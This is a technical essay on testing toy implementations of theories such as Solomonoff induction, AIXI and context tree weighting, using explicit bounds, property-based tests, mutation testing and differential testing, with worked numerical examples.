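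Testing the bound can also reveal a bug in a program that satisfies the limit theorem. Suppose a bug makes the predictor learn only from odd-numbered tosses. Its predictions still converge to the truth, but too slowly to stay within the bound, and its total reaches 0.361 at step 10.

All these figures are averages over every possible string, each weighted by its probability under the true coin. At step 6 the program has seen five tosses, so the tester needs only 32 strings. A single run is not enough, because a correct program can exceed 0.347 by bad luck. If the 1/4 coin begins with two 1s, as it does one time in sixteen, the correct predictor's total on that run is 0.406 after three steps. But very large totals are rare. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, prove that for a measure of error that is never smaller than the squared error,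 the probability that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2).

The factor of two affects whether and when a program fails the test. If a tester adds up the errors for both symbols but keeps the bound at 0.347, the correct program fails at step 4. If the tester adds up the errors for only one symbol but uses a bound of 0.693, the program that never updates passes until step 12.

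### From two coins to Solomonoff

Solomonoff's theorem is the same bound with w = 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source. Substituting this weight gives ½ × K(μ) × ln 2, which equals the K × ln √2 in the original guarantee. However, K is not computable (Hutter, 2006, *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*), so nobody can calculate the weight exactly.

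A tester can bound the weight from one side, because K is at most the length of any program that computes the source, whether or not it is the shortest. But this works only for a fixed universal machine, and many statements of the theorem leave the machine open and add an unspecified constant to K. Hutter considers constants of 100 bits reasonable, "maybe even" 2^30. A constant of 2^30 bits would allow an additional squared error of about 372 million. For a finite class, the programmer chooses the weights, so the tester can read them off.

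If a toy implementation only approximates its mixture, the bound needs an extra term. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the approximation by η, the number of bits by which the program's expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's on data drawn from the mixture. They prove that the squared error summed over all symbols is at most about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w), where w is the source's weight in the mixture. If w is 2^−10 and η is only 0.01 bits, the first term is 10 and the second is 10.24, so the approximation roughly doubles the bound.

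A penalty of this order does occur in the worst case. Li and Teng construct a program that follows the mixture except after one rare opening, where it answers 50:50 for a while. If the mixture gives that opening a probability of 2^−10, ten such answers add less than 0.01 bits to the average loss. For a source that always produces the opening, all ten are bad predictions. When Li and Teng average over sources according to their prior weights, the excess error is only of order η. A program can therefore score well on average and still fail seriously on one hypothesis, which is another reason to test each source separately.

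### Unknown constants and limits

Theorists often leave out constants, as when they write that a sorting algorithm needs O(n log n) comparisons, meaning at most c × n log n for some constant c once n is large enough. Sanders and Fleischer, in *Asymptotic Complexity from Experiments?*, point out that no experiment can falsify such a claim, because even clearly quadratic growth in the measurements might slow down beyond the largest input tested. They recommend testing a stronger hypothesis with an explicit constant, such as "at most 3n log n comparisons". One input that needs more refutes this hypothesis, although the O(n log n) claim may still be true with a larger constant. The explicit constant also has to be fairly small, since a bound of 100,000 × n log n would be very hard to refute even if the true growth were faster than n log n.

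*Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an audit that exposed a bug in software for differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one person's data can affect the results of a computation. The program's claimed privacy loss was 0.21, which means that including a person's data may raise the probability of any result by at most about 23 per cent, plus a tiny allowance. The audit measured a larger effect and rejected the claim with 99.9999999 per cent confidence. This was possible because the claim included an explicit constant. The same measurements could not have refuted a claim that the privacy loss was merely finite.

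Statements about limits need a similar substitute. For mixture predictors, the bound on total squared error can serve as one, because it limits how often a prediction can be far off. With the two coins, the expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by more than 0.1 is at most 0.347/0.01, or about 35. A finite test can refute this claim, although the claim doesn't limit how late the last such error can occur.

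For other theorems, proof mining can extract finite statements from the proofs. It often gives a *rate of metastability*, which is a deadline by which a sequence must have stayed nearly constant for some stretch, though perhaps not for good. For example, the running total for Solomonoff's M(x) only rises and never exceeds 1, so it can rise by 0.1 or more in at most ten separate periods. If the run is split into periods ending at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total must rise by less than 0.1 in at least one of the first eleven, the last of which ends at step 2,048. *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (2024) notes that explicit rates of this kind are often available where an ordinary rate of convergence is not. According to *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (2026), essentially all the convergence results that proof mining has produced for random processes come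 with an ordinary rate or a rate of metastability.

In the M(x) example, the metastable statement adds nothing to a direct check that the total rises and stays below 1. The statement is more useful for sequences without such a simple structure.

### Optimality over an infinite class

Pareto optimality was one of the original guarantees for AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better in one environment, another computable environment rewards the original policy and punishes the rival at the point where the two diverge. Even a program that chooses its actions at random would therefore pass a test of Pareto optimality over this class.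 In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the guarantee is the set of all executions, which is the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property.

A claim that a program "acts like AIXI" can be just as empty if it doesn't specify the prior. Leike and Hutter show that for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the uniquely best one under some universal prior, on every history that the policy can produce. They use a dogmatic prior, which gives high weight to an environment that punishes any departure from the policy. Following the policy never produces evidence against that environment, so its weight stays high. Whatever a toy implementation does in its maze, some version of AIXI would therefore do the same.

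For a fixed prior, optimality is a safety property. Leike and Hutter use the fact that two policies with the same first k steps can differ in value by at most the discounted weight of the later steps. So if a policy falls short of the best by some margin, a finite table of its actions determines that it does. A tester still can't check the table, because that would require the values of policies under an uncomputable mixture. A test can refute a guarantee only if the guarantee is a safety property and the tester can recognise the violation.

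A violation is easy to recognise when the class of computable environments is finite and the horizon is short. If the agent has two actions, the environment has two possible responses, and the run lasts three steps, there are only 128 distinct plans. The tester can calculate the expected reward of each one, and if any is higher than that of the program's plan, the claim that the program is optimal is false.

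### Testing the lemmas behind a limit theorem

When a theorem is only about a limit, its proof usually contains finite statements that a tester can check instead. In the proof that a mixture predictor converges, every step but the last is finite. The last step argues that if the prediction were off by more than 0.1 infinitely often, the squared errors would add up to infinity, which contradicts the bound. Among the finite steps, Pinsker's inequality is a fact about numbers and holds whatever the program does. The others depend on the code, whose probabilities must satisfy dominance and multiply correctly from one symbol to the next.

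Checking dominance directly is more sensitive than checking the total error. Two tosses are enough to reject the program that always predicts 1/2, because it gives the string 00 a probability of 0.25, while dominance for the 1/4 coin requires at least 1/2 × 9/16 ≈ 0.281.

| Faulty program | Breaks the error bound | Breaks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 1/2 | At step 6 | On the string 00 |
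| Always predicts 1/4 | At step 2, if the true coin is 3/4 | On the string 1 |
| Learns only from odd-numbered tosses | At step 10 | On the string 000 |

A failed lemma also helps locate the bug, since the tester knows which string and inequality to look at. The same approach suits logical induction, whose proof relies on finite conditions such as the daily limit on the traders' gains.

Getting from the lemmas to the theorem still requires a proof. The lemmas must hold at every length, and a test can check only finitely many lengths. A program that follows the correct rule for twenty steps and then predicts 1/2 forever satisfies dominance on every string of up to twenty symbols, but it never converges. Ruling this out requires showing from the code that the program follows the same rule at every step.

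The published proof may also be wrong. Solomonoff's theorem implies that predictions converge with probability 1, so they may still fail to converge on exceptional sequences. Two publications contained an erroneous proof of a stronger claim, that a universal predictor converges on every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal predictor that fails to converge on one such sequence. These exceptions have a total probability of zero, so sampling data from the source would almost certainly never have produced one.

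A lemma can be false too, even when the theorem it supports is true. *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, a library of machine-checked proofs, includes convergence theorems for sequence prediction that Milovanov published in 2024. It also contains a counterexample to one lemma in the printed proof. A correct program could fail a test based on that lemma, so a tester who finds a violation should check the mathematics as well as the code.

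## How does property-based testing turn a theorem into a test?

Dominance holds for every finite class of hypotheses, every choice of prior weights and every string, so checking a few strings by hand covers very little of it. In property-based testing, the tester writes such a general statement as code and runs it on many generated inputs to look for a counterexample.

### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

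Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced QuickCheck, a property-based testing tool for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a generator, which produces random inputs, and a property, a function that returns true or false for each input. QuickCheck tries 100 inputs by default. If the property is false for one of them, QuickCheck stops and prints that input as a counterexample.

Claessen and Hughes's first example is a function that reverses lists. Reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. When they deliberately wrote the property without swapping the order, QuickCheck refuted it on its first try, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

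Random counterexamples are often too large to be informative, so Andy Gill, an early user, added what is now called shrinking. After a failure, the tool tries smaller versions of the input, keeps one that still fails, and repeats. *Property-Based Testing by Elaborating Proof Outlines* (2024) points out that this process ends at a local minimum, so a smaller counterexample may still exist.

The leading tool for Python is Hypothesis. *Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its shrinking with an addition function that wrongly subtracts when the first number is above 10,000. Hypothesis reduces the failure to the inputs 10,001 and 1, which shows where the bug begins.

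### Translating a theorem

The generator produces inputs that meet the theorem's assumptions, and the property checks the theorem's conclusion. For dominance, the generator might draw between one and five coins, a prior weight w for each, and a string x of up to twelve symbols. The property checks that the program's probability for x is at least w × ν(x) for every coin ν.

For the faulty predictor that learns only from odd-numbered tosses, the first failure might involve five coins and eleven symbols, from which the tester would learn little. Shrinking can reduce it to the two coins from the earlier example and the string 000. The size of this counterexample is a clue to the bug. With one coin there is nothing to learn, and with only two symbols the bug has no effect, because the skipped second toss first matters when the program predicts the third.

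The tester has to use finite prefixes to test a statement about infinite sequences. Claessen and Hughes check that two infinite lists are equal by comparing their first n elements, and they let the tool generate n as well.

A test can fail because the program, the specification or the test-data generator is wrong. In Claessen and Hughes's experience, errors were split about evenly among the three. In one case study, on an algorithm that matches logical terms, QuickCheck found errors in their specification but none in the program.

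### Properties that suit toy theories

Five kinds of property are useful for testing toy implementations and don't need a table of correct answers. The examples use the two coins that produce a 1 with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, respectively.

| Kind of property | Example |
|---|---|
| Probabilities add up to one | After any string, the predictions for 0 and 1 add up to 1 |
| The order of independent updates does not matter | The program makes the same prediction after 01 as after 10 |
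| Renaming symbols changes nothing | If 0 and 1 swap places in the data and in both coins, their predicted probabilities swap too |
| A bound holds | The mixture gives every string at least half the probability that either coin gives it |
| A special case has a known answer | If the class contains only one coin, the mixture predicts exactly as that coin does |

Each of these properties depends on assumptions. The probabilities under Solomonoff's M can add up to less than one. The order of the tosses is irrelevant only because both coins treat tosses as independent. If the class included a source that tends to repeat its last symbol, a correct program would fail a test that reorders them. M doesn't satisfy the renaming property exactly, because a fixed universal machine may need a longer program to print a string with its 0s and 1s swapped.

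### How a faulty program can pass

#### The generator misses the hard cases

The tester has to make the generator frequently produce the unusual inputs that can expose faults. The Hypothesis project's article *tests as complete specifications* describes a faulty search function that fails only when a list contains the same value several times. The test usually has to run between two and five times before it produces such a list. For mixture predictors, a generator that draws coin biases uniformly between 0 and 1 will almost never produce a coin that always lands on the same side. If a class contains only such coins, every hypothesis can give a string zero probability, and a program that doesn't check for this then divides by zero. For agents, the equivalent case is an exact tie between two actions.

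Generating suitable test data takes skill. Of 213 questions about Hypothesis that de Oliveira and colleagues collected from a programmers' forum, 37 per cent were about generating data. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that generic random inputs would almost never trigger. AI agents told to write property-based tests found between 42 and 83 per cent of the bugs, depending on the model.

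#### The assumptions discard nearly every input

A tester can also generate arbitrary inputs and throw away those that violate the assumptions. Claessen and Hughes did this to test a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The test passed, but mostly on very short lists, because a short random list is much more likely to be sorted than a long one. In one run, only 19 of the 100 lists kept had more than one element. In their case study on matching terms, over 95 per cent of the tests were trivial in a similar way. Claessen and Hughes warn of a "false sense of security".

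The generator should build valid inputs directly. For instance, random prior weights will almost never add up to exactly one, so the generator should draw positive whole numbers and divide each by their total.

#### The test copies the code

A property cannot fail if its expected value comes from the code under test and changes with the bug. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) gives an example from an air traffic control simulator in which waiting aircraft fly loops of a set width. A planted bug lowered a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loops 24 per cent too narrow. The test allowed an error of only 6 per cent but still passed, because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected values from published flight procedures instead, the property tests caught 21 of the 46 planted bugs in that part of the program, up from 12.

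The dominance test is open to the same mistake. In the earlier example, the program gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2^−12 where the paper has 2^−10. If the test reads the weight from the program, it compares the mixture with the wrong bound and passes, so the tester has to copy the weight from the paper.

#### The tolerance hides the error

Computers round decimal fractions, so two calculations that should agree may differ in the last digits. Claessen and Hughes mention that even the rule (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) fails for such numbers. Testers therefore allow a small difference, but this tolerance can hide a bug.

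Suppose a bug makes the two-coin predictor update its weights twice after every toss. The shortest strings that break dominance have four symbols. One is 0100, to which the program gives a probability of 0.0525, while the bound is 0.0527. On longer strings, the shortfall never exceeds about 0.002, so a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would never catch this bug. With Python's exact fractions, the dominance test needs no tolerance. In larger programs, where exact fractions are too slow, the tester can compare ratios instead of differences. On 01010, for example, the program's probability is 15 per cent below the bound.

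### Testing every small case

SmallCheck, another Haskell library, tests a property on every input up to a chosen size instead of on a random sample. According to its documentation, a program that fails in some cases "almost always fails in some simple case".

Exhaustive testing suits mixture predictors because their inputs are simple. If the biases are multiples of 1/4, there are ten pairs of different coins. Combining these with nine pairs of weights in tenths and 8,191 strings of up to twelve symbols gives about 737,000 cases. If dominance holds in all of them, the tester knows that the program satisfies it throughout that range, which a passing random test would not establish.

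Some evidence suggests that small cases reveal most bugs. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) reports large experiments in which automatic tests on small inputs often found bugs with high probability, and larger inputs brought diminishing benefits. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) offers an explanation for programs that treat large inputs in essentially the same way as smaller versions of them. For example, a five-line routine that searches a list is unlikely to work at every size up to 1,007 and fail at 1,008. For one class of these programs, the paper proves that if any input causes a failure, a small one does.

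The explanation doesn't cover programs that switch methods at some threshold. In *Why not use smallcheck?* (2026), a Haskell forum discussion, one participant points to sorting programs that use a simple method for lists of fewer than about 18 elements and a different one for longer lists. To illustrate the problem, they tested a function that fails only on lists of 18 or more elements. SmallCheck ran about 65,000 tests in ten minutes without getting close to an input that fails.

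Mixture predictors have a threshold of this kind. A string of 1,100 fair coin tosses has probability 2^−1100, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. A program that multiplies probabilities directly would pass every test on short strings but fail on long ones, so exhaustive tests should be combined with a few very long inputs. For general software, SmallCheck's documentation now describes the library as "largely obsolete" and recommends random generators with shrinking.

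### When the formula is wrong

In the next example, a property test refutes a published formula while the code is correct. Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get better answers from a language model. A program draws n answers from a reference model, scores each one with a reward function and returns the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the output away from the reference model, many papers give the KL divergence as

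ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To test the formula, the generator picks n and a few possible answers with random probabilities and distinct rewards. The program lists every possible set of n draws, works out how often each answer wins and computes the exact divergence. The property is that this divergence equals the formula's value.

The property fails for two equally likely answers and n = 2. There are four equally likely pairs of draws, and three of them contain the better answer. Best-of-2 therefore returns the better answer with probability 3/4, and the divergence is

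3/4 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 1/4 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131.

The formula gives ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193. The exact calculation is short enough to check by hand, so the tester can rule out a bug in the code. Shrinking could go one step further, to a model with only one possible answer. Best-of-2 then changes nothing, so the divergence is 0, but the formula still gives 0.193.

| n | Exact divergence, two equally likely answers | Formula |
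|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 3.615 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two-answer example and cites six papers that state the formula as an equality. It proves that the formula is only an upper bound. In the example, the exact divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693), while the formula grows without limit.

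The formula is exact if each answer is so improbable that the program never draws the same one twice. We can place all answers on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) so that a draw from the reference model is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The best of n draws then has density n × u^(n−1) at position u. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over best-of-n draws, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If there are only a few possible answers, each one covers a stretch of the scale. Merging positions into stretches can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound.

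Beirami and colleagues note that earlier work left the assumption about improbable answers implicit. The assumption is often reasonable for long texts, so a test on a realistic example could easily miss the error. The discrepancy is clearest in the smallest cases. Even with ten equally likely answers and n = 2, the exact divergence is 0.189, which is close enough to the formula's value to pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01.

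Once the tester changes "equals" to "is at most", the property holds. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula in this corrected form. But the new property is a much weaker test of code, because a program that always returns 0 would pass, so the tester should keep 0.131 as a known answer for the special case.

Beirami and colleagues also propose a better estimate of the divergence and conjecture that its average never falls below the true value. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated experiments have produced no counterexample. This is good evidence for the conjecture on inputs like those tested, though the experiments could have missed a rare exception.

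### Planting bugs to test the tests

A passing test may be unable to fail. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an AI agent's test that passed only because the surrounding code suppressed every error. When the agent removed that code, the test failed and revealed a real bug.

Mutation testing systematically checks whether tests can fail. A tool plants one small bug in each of many copies of the program, as Leotta and colleagues did with scikit-learn, and runs the tests on every copy. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

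The table applies this to the two-coin predictor and the five properties above. For each bug and property, it shows a shortest input on which the bug violates the property, or a dash if the bug passes.

| Planted bug | Adds up to one | Order | Renaming | Dominance | Single coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates the weights | – | – | – | 00 | – |
| Ignores every second toss | – | 01 and 10 | – | 000 | – |
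| Updates twice after each toss | – | – | – | 0100 | – |
| Does not rescale the weights after an update | 0 | – | – | 00 | 0 |
| Prior weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.5 each | – | – | Empty string | 00 | – |

Dominance kills all five mutants, and the other four properties together kill three. A tester who had written only those four would see from the two surviving mutants that the tests barely check how the program learns. If the tester included dominance but tried only strings of up to three symbols, the mutant that updates twice would survive.

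Some surviving mutants are harmless because the change doesn't affect any output. No test can kill them, so the tester has to identify them by reading the code. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) proposes counting a mutant as killed only if a test makes it violate the property being tested. This ties the score to the specification, but it also increases the number of irrelevant mutants, because many changes to the output don't affect whether a given property holds.

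Another common measure of a test suite is code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing generators, rejects this measure, arguing that higher coverage doesn't always reveal more bugs. In the two-coin example, a single long string would execute every line of the predictor, whatever the test then checked.

*Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) explains that mutation testing assumes programmers write nearly correct programs and that tests which detect simple faults also detect complex ones. These assumptions are a weakness when testing toy theories. Implementing the wrong definition of value for AIXI is more than a simple slip, and a tool that swaps plus and minus signs will not produce that mistake. The *Etna* platform uses hand-written mutants, each of which violates some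 part of the specification. Someone testing a toy implementation can do the same and plant the misreadings that seem most likely, such as the wrong value function or a missing prior.

### What these tests find in practice

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent read the documentation and code of 100 Python packages, propose properties and test them with Hypothesis. The agent examined 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports chosen at random from the 80 per cent that an AI model had scored highest. They considered 28 valid (56 per cent) and 16 worth sending to the developers. The sample is small, and the two often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. When a model ranked the reports using a better scoring guide, 18 of the top 21 were valid.

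One of the bugs was in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Samples from the Wald distribution can never be negative, but NumPy sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding errors. The test could detect this from the mathematical property alone, without the correct value of any sample. NumPy's developers accepted a fix that reduced the relative error by a factor of nearly ten billion.

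Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. For some years it returned a day that was not a Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function was using the older Julian calendar. As in the best-of-n example, the mistake was in the property rather than the code.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) used mutation testing on 40 projects to compare property-based tests with ordinary unit tests, which check particular inputs chosen by the programmer. The average property-based test killed about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, but unit tests killed more mutants in total. Canedo reports that, of the 1,610 mutants in the study that some test killed, unit tests killed 1,365 and property-based tests killed 467, including 245 that no unit test killed.

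The added benefit can be much smaller. In Canedo's simulator, which already had 3,819 hand-written tests, the property-based tests killed only 3 of 366 mutants that the other tests had missed. But this result comes from one system by one author, and some of the properties had the copying problem described above.

Running the same property for longer seems to help little. Ravi and Coblenz found 76 per cent of their detected mutants within the first 20 inputs, and Canedo reports that they found 96 per cent within 350. Jing and colleagues chose bugs that were hard to trigger, so for those a better generator matters more than a longer run. An extra hour is usually better spent writing a new property or improving the generator.

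## How can a second program show that the first is wrong?

A program can usually satisfy a property and still return wrong answers. Dominance requires the two-coin mixture to give the string 00 a probability of at least 0.281, so a program that returns 0.30 passes, although the correct value is 0.3125. A second program that computes the same quantity gives the tester an exact value to compare with on every input. In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two programs that should agree and examines every disagreement.

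The second program can be a slow one that follows the definition literally, a formal model of the first, or another team's implementation of the same paper.

| Comparison | What a disagreement means | What agreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Fast program and brute-force enumeration | One of them has a bug, usually the fast one | The fast program is right on these inputs, unless both share a mistake |
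| Production code and executable specification | The code is wrong, the specification is wrong, or nobody had settled the point | The code matches the specification, which may itself be wrong |
| Independent implementations | At least one departs from the paper, or the paper leaves a choice open | The programmers read the paper in the same way, rightly or wrongly |

When the two programs disagree, the tester has to work out the answer by hand or go back to the specification to find out which one is wrong.

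### A fast program against brute force

Context tree weighting is the predictor in MC-AIXI, the best-known approximation to AIXI. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) presented it as a way to compress data. It suits differential testing because a short calculation gives exactly the same result as a very large mixture, and a second program can compute that mixture directly in small cases.

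Each hypothesis in the mixture is a suffix tree, a rule for how the next symbol depends on the recent past. The simplest tree uses the same coin for every symbol. Another uses one coin after a 0 and a different coin after a 1. A third uses one coin after a 0, another after 01 and another after 11. The depth of a tree is the largest number of past symbols it uses to choose a coin. The biases of the coins are unknown.

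#### The estimate and the recursion

To predict with a coin of unknown bias, the method uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate. After a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

The first symbol therefore has probability 1/2 either way. After one 0, the probability of another 0 is 3/4, so the string 00 gets 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

The fast program keeps a single tree of contexts. Each node stands for a recent past, such as "the last symbol was 1", and holds a count of the zeros and ones that followed that past. The program computes the estimate for each node from its counts, then works from the deepest nodes to the root with the rule

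weighted(node) = ½ × estimate(node) + ½ × weighted(child 0) × weighted(child 1).

A node at the maximum depth has no children, so its weighted value is its estimate. The weighted value at the root is the probability of the whole string.

Willems and colleagues prove that this value equals an explicit mixture over all suffix trees up to the maximum depth. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the method as a practical approximation to Solomonoff's prior, because it gives simpler trees more weight. A tree's weight halves at each node shallower than the maximum depth, where the tree could either stop or split. With a maximum depth of 2, the single-node tree has weight 1/2 and the other four trees have weight 1/8 each.

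#### A check by hand

With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, each with a weight of 1/2. Suppose the data are 0101 and the symbol just before them is a 1.

The single-node tree uses one coin for all four symbols, so it gives them

1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128.

The split tree uses one coin after a 1 and another after a 0. Both zeros in the data follow a 1, so the first coin's sequence is 00, which it assigns probability 3/8. Both ones follow a 0, so the second coin's sequence is 11, which it also assigns probability 3/8. The product is 9/64.

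The mixture is therefore ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 9/64 = 21/256. At this depth, the recursion does the same sum, so the example can expose a mistake in the counts or the estimate but hardly tests the recursion. The next depth tests the recursion more. Suppose the two symbols before the data are 01 and the data are 11. Three of the five trees use the same coin for both symbols and each give 3/8. The other two use a separate coin for each symbol and each give 1/4. With the weights above, the direct sum and the recursion both give 11/32.

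The table shows what three mistakes would do in these two cases.

| Mistake | Depth 1: 0101 after 1 | Depth 2: 11 after 01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21/256 | 11/32 |
| The fast program reads the past in the wrong order | 21/256 | 10/32 |
| The brute-force program gives every tree equal weight | 21/256 | 13/40 |
| Both programs add 1 to each count instead of ½ | 13/180 in both | 5/16 in both |

Reading the past in the wrong order makes no difference when there is only one past symbol. At depth 2, the fast program gives 10/32 but the enumeration gives 11/32. This bug would be hard to find by checking the simpler properties, because the faulty program is still a mixture and its probabilities still add up to one.

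In the third row, the error is in the reference implementation. Someone who has read only that the method averages over all trees would naturally guess that the weights are equal, which happens to be right at depth 1.

The comparison misses the last mistake because both programs call the same faulty function and agree on every input. Adding 1 to each count gives the Laplace estimate, a reasonable predictor with weaker guarantees. Willems and colleagues prove that the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate needs at most ½ log₂ n + 1 more bits than the best possible coin for a string of n symbols, and note that no such uniform bound holds for Laplace's. A property test of this bound catches the mistake after two symbols. The best coin for 00 gives it probability 1, so the bound requires the estimate to give it at least 0.354. The correct estimate gives 0.375, but Laplace's gives 0.333.

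A published example would also catch a program that reads the past in the wrong order. Willems and colleagues work through a tree of depth 3 in which the data 0110100 follow 010, and the correct probability is 95/32768. The faulty program returns 145/32768, which is higher, so the bug would look like an improvement on this string.

#### Exact fractions

The proof that the recursion equals the mixture assumes exact arithmetic. If both programs use exact fractions, their results must be identical, so any difference means there is a fault in one of them. The test then needs no tolerance that could hide a bug.

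A practical version of the program will probably use floating-point logarithms for speed. The tester can run it and the exact version on the same inputs, and the results should differ only by a very small relative error from rounding.

#### Where enumeration stops

A suffix tree of depth at most d is either a single node or a pair of trees of depth at most d − 1. The number of trees is therefore one more than the square of the number for the previous depth limit, which gives 2, 5, 26 and 677 trees for limits of 1 to 4. Checking all 677 trees on every string of up to ten symbols, after each of the 16 possible pasts, takes about 22 million tree evaluations, which a computer can manage. There are 458,330 trees for a limit of 5 and about 210 billion for a limit of 6.

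For greater depths, the tester needs a different reference. An efficient program updates only the nodes that match the preceding symbols, which is 17 nodes per symbol at depth 16. A simpler program can recount everything from the start and apply the rule to all 131,071 nodes. The published proof covers the recursion at every depth, so the simpler program can serve as the reference once enumeration has confirmed it on small trees.

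### Production code against an executable specification

Many programs don't have a mathematical definition that a tester can enumerate. The specification can then be a program itself, written to be read and reasoned about. Amazon used this method for Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a formal model of the language, proofs about the model, and random tests that compare the model with the production Rust code. The team first wrote the model in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and later moved to Lean.

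The Lean model has 1,673 lines, and its proofs take another 5,714. The corresponding Rust code has 15,693 lines, partly because it includes optimisations, helpful error messages and a parser that the model lacks. A reference implementation can also be fast. In the tests, the model typically took 6 microseconds to decide whether to allow a request, and the Rust code took 10.

Testing uncovered 21 bugs and proof uncovered 4. All 4 were in the validator, which checks a rule for errors before anyone uses it. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. It was found because Lean accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that it terminates. Random testing missed it because such inputs are extremely unlikely to come up.

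Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model found 10 of the 21 bugs from testing, and property-based tests of the Rust code found the other 11. The 10 disagreements were often not simply errors in the production code. Disselkoen and colleagues describe two as incorrect behaviour in Rust and one as an error in the model, which rejected a valid internet address. They describe the other seven only as differences. In one of these, the two programs measured the length of a piece of text in different units. Nobody had decided which was right, and the team eventually removed the feature because it confused users.

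These results depended on the generator. If the tester generates rules, data and requests separately, most rules refer to things that don't exist, and the test mainly exercises the error-handling code. The team generated them together so they would match. Even then, 35.5 per cent of the conditions in the rules were just "true" or "false". A new generator that also produced other kinds of expression cut the share to 9.7 per cent. The 2024 totals appear to be the latest published, but the team was still adjusting its generators in 2026, according to the references in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026).

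Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed, each because no test reached the relevant code or input. None of the nine is a mistake shared by the model and the Rust code, though such a mistake would be the hardest to notice.

### Independent implementations against each other

Researchers often have neither an enumerable definition nor a formal model, but have several programs meant to implement the same algorithm. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five implementations of PPO, a widely used algorithm for training agents by reward. They found 23 papers that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable.

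The researchers gave all five programs the same settings and used each to train five agents per game on 56 Atari video games. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines (the original) beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15 per cent.

The three better programs performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. To find out why, the researchers read the code, removed one difference at a time and retrained the agents. Of the three differences they identified, one mattered. Baselines allowed longer games than the other two programs because its library had a different default limit. In the game Atlantis, its agents averaged about 2.1 million points, compared with roughly 0.9 million for the other two. With the same limit, its average fell to 0.85 million. Matching the limits removed the significant differences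 in three of the nine games.

I would not treat the other six as all being undiscovered bugs. Hundal and colleagues tested each game separately with a 5 per cent threshold, so about three of the 56 games would be expected to show a significant difference even if the programs were identical. If the threshold is divided by 56 to allow for this, four games differ before the change and only one, Chopper Command, differs after it. In that game, Baselines scored about 900 points and the others scored between 5,500 and 6,100.

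Here the original implementation differed from the other two. A tester who trusted the majority would call the original wrong, while one who treated the original as the standard would call the other two wrong. Neither conclusion follows, because the length limit is part of the games' set-up rather than part of PPO. The disagreement revealed a choice that can more than double a score and that a description of the algorithm would not specify.

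Such choices can affect research conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments from an earlier study of another algorithm, DDPG, using a different implementation. The earlier study had recommended values for three settings. One recommendation held up, but the other two recommended values were each no better than at least one alternative.

### Separate authors can make the same mistake

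In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers wanted to build safety-critical systems on the assumption that two people who write a program separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating matching outputs as correct.

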